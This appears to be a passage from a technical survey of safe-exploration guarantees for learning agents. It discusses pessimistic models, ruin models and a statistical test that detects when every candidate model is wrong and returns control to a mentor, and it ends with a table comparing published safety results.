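Requiring a model to be pessimistic is weaker than requiring it to be close to the truth. If a model predicts a fire behind the loading-bay door when there is really a drop, it is wrong about everything behind that door, but a robot relying on it still stays out.

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* states the pessimism condition formally for deterministic environments. Its model f̂ gives a set of possible next states for each state x and action u, while the true environment f gives exactly one. The usual requirement is that the set contains the true next state. The weaker condition uses a danger score G. If the robot steers as well as it can but the model's worst case comes true at every step, and it reaches a forbidden state after n steps, the score is γ^n. If it never does, the score is 0. With γ = 0.9, a forbidden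 state scores 1 and a state ten steps away from one scores 0.35. The condition is that for every x and u,

max G(x′) over all x′ in f̂(x, u) ≥ G(f(x, u)).

In words, the worst next state that the model considers possible is at least as dangerous as the real one. (The sentence that introduces the formula in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round.)

The paper argues for this condition in its discussion section without a formal proof, but the proof is short. If the robot classifies an action as safe, the worst predicted next state has a score of 0. By the condition, the real next state also has a score of 0, so at least one action there counts as safe too, and the same holds at every later step. The argument uses the condition only for actions that the robot classifies as safe, so the model's errors about other actions don't affect it.

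Suppose the robot brakes on a landing and stops after 1.2 meters, while the model predicts between 1.5 and 1.8 meters. The model's range doesn't contain the true distance, but the robot never brakes too late for the edge of the stairs, because it plans for 1.8 meters. However, it also doesn't move when the edge is between 1.2 and 1.8 meters ahead, although it could stop in time.

In practice, a small increase in the Lipschitz constant can sharply reduce how much the agent explores. The paper's algorithm finds the largest feasible zone, measures everything inside it, uses the constant to rule out predictions elsewhere, and repeats. In one simulated task, the agent controls the speed of a point on a line. It eventually explored all of the largest truly safe zone with the correct constant of 1.73, and also with 1.90. With 2.00, a 16 percent overestimate, it explored 1.08 percent of that zone.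 On a pendulum, raising the constant from 3 to 4 reduced the explored share from 52 to 8.6 percent. There were no safety violations, but the initial models in both tasks were sets centered on the true dynamics and so always contained them. The experiments therefore did not test the weaker condition.

For a robot with many models, one pessimistic model is enough, provided that Bayes' rule doesn't push its weight towards zero, as it did with the drop in the loading bay. Cohen and Hutter's ruin models avoid this by matching another model's predictions until a given event happens.

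This trick works on a finite list that omits the true model. Suppose a list has 500 floor plans and a ruin version of each, all with equal prior weight, and at least one of them always fits the data. Some model then always has a posterior of at least 1/1,000. Either it is a ruin model, or its ruin version has the same posterior because the two have made identical predictions. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.999 therefore always consults at least one ruin model and never itself causes the event, whatever the real building is like. This threshold is far milder than the one for the infinite class.

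But the designer has to name the event, and the robot has to recognize it from the history and the action it is about to take. This works for "pushing the loading-bay door" but not for "falling down a drop that is on none of the plans." A designer who can name the action could program the robot to call the mentor before taking it, so the finite list adds little here. The infinite class is valuable because it contains ruin models for events nobody thought of.

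Bengio and colleagues list a related open problem, which is to find bounds that need only partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what might go wrong before they do something risky. Such an explanation would not need to describe the rest of the world correctly.

### Noticing that every model is wrong

The robot could also check whether any of its models still predicts well, and return control to the mentor if none does. The inequality behind Bengio and colleagues' guardrail is enough to build such a test.

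The test needs a rival forecaster q, which can be any method that gives probabilities for the next observation. After t observations, the robot calculates for each model ν the ratio

S(ν) = q(x₁, …, x_t) / ν(x₁, …, x_t),

where each probability takes the robot's actions as given. It raises the alarm when S(ν) is at least 1/δ for every model on the list. If one of the models is true, its ratio starts at 1 and never rises on average, so by Ville's inequality it has at most probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ. There can be no alarm until it does. So the probability of a false alarm over the whole run is at most δ, however long the run is and however many models are on the list.

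Suppose the list contains the 99 slip probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99, and the cleaners wax the landing once a week. The rival counts slips and crossings separately for each weekday and forecasts a slip with probability (slips + 1)/(crossings + 2). The robot crosses once a day and slips, harmlessly, on every waxing day and on no other. After six weeks, the rival's forecasts have given the data 37 times the probability that the best model on the list, 0.14, gives them. After seven weeks, the ratio is about 255, so with δ = 1 percent the alarm goes off during the seventh week.

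Given enough time, the same test would also reject models that are good enough. If the true slip probability is 0.137 every day, none of the 99 models is exactly right, and a rival that learns the rate will eventually predict better than all of them. The designer can allow for this by multiplying the threshold by e^ε at every step. The false-alarm guarantee then covers every environment for which the list contains a model that never underestimates the probability of an observation by more than a factor of e^ε. If the true probability is 0.137 and the model's is 0.14, a factor of 1.0035 per step is enough. This raises the threshold from 100 to about 119 after seven weeks, so the robot still detects the waxing.

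The test can't detect a trap that has not affected the data. Suppose two buildings are identical except for what is behind the loading-bay door, and the list contains only the one with a floor there. Until somebody pushes the door, the robot's observations have the same probabilities in both buildings. Any alarm rule is therefore equally likely to go off before the first push in either building, and for the building on the list that probability is at most the false-alarm rate δ. If δ is 1 percent, the test has at least a 99 percent chance of raising no alarm before the first push in the building with the drop. A better rival or a faster computer would not change this.

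Rare traps are nearly as hard to detect, because if the models put a small chance of falling at zero, the agent gets no evidence that the models are wrong until it falls.

Plaut and colleagues' agent would ask for help at the loading-bay door if its measure of distance counts the door as unfamiliar. It checks how much the present situation resembles earlier ones, while a misfit test checks how good the earlier predictions were. A robot could use both, but neither removes the need for a reliable mentor. If the misfit is permanent, the mentor may have to stay in control until someone supplies a better list.

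### How the existing results compare

In the table, "outside the class" refers to a true environment that the class of models omits.

| Result | True environment outside the class | Harm over the whole run | Works without resets | Requests for help | Dependence on the class | What someone must know or supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Not covered | Limited, as part of regret | Yes | Limited | Power of N | A mentor who is safe in every state |
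| Cohen and Hutter | Not covered | Limited for new events | Yes | Become rare, at no stated rate | 1/w | A mentor who avoids the event |
| Bengio and colleagues | Not covered | Limited for each action | Yes | No mentor | 1/w | The true model's prior weight |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | Covered for safety, not for requests | No simple new events | Yes | Limited | ln(1/w), multiplied by L | Mentors who stay safe after taking over |
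| Vignola and colleagues | Finite list may omit it, infinite class may not | Expected cost limited in each episode | No | No mentor | Exponential in B² and in the number of state dimensions | The norm bound B and a safe first policy |
| Prajapat and colleagues, online version | Not covered | None, with high probability | Yes | No mentor | Worst case over plausible models | A noise limit and a safe region |
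| Plaut and colleagues | Covered, but the mentor's policy must be in its class | Limited | Yes | Limited | Dimension of the policy class | Distances between states |
| Sridharan and Yoo | Not covered | None, with high probability | No lasting state | No mentor | Eluder dimension | Some safe actions |
| Appel and Kosoy | Covered if a partial model is correct | Not limited | No | No mentor | ln N and a coefficient | A correct partial model |
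| *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* | Covered if the model is pessimistic | None | Yes, from any chosen starting state | No mentor | Lipschitz constant | That constant and a first feasible zone |

The row for Vignola and colleagues probably has the narrowest gap. Their theorem already covers a finite list that omits the truth, with a stated distance and an explicit f, but it requires resets, and they leave a guarantee without them for future work. Prajapat and colleagues avoid resets by carrying out only plans that end in a region the agent knows to be safe, and the return to that region could take the place of the reset. If a proof can combine the two, the T in Vignola and colleagues' safety margin would be the length of one plan. The margins for all the plans in a run of H steps would then add up to a total proportional to H·T instead of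 H². For plans of 100 steps and a year of one-second steps, that total would be about 300,000 times smaller. The combined theorem would still need the norm bound B, which measurements from the safe region can't supply.
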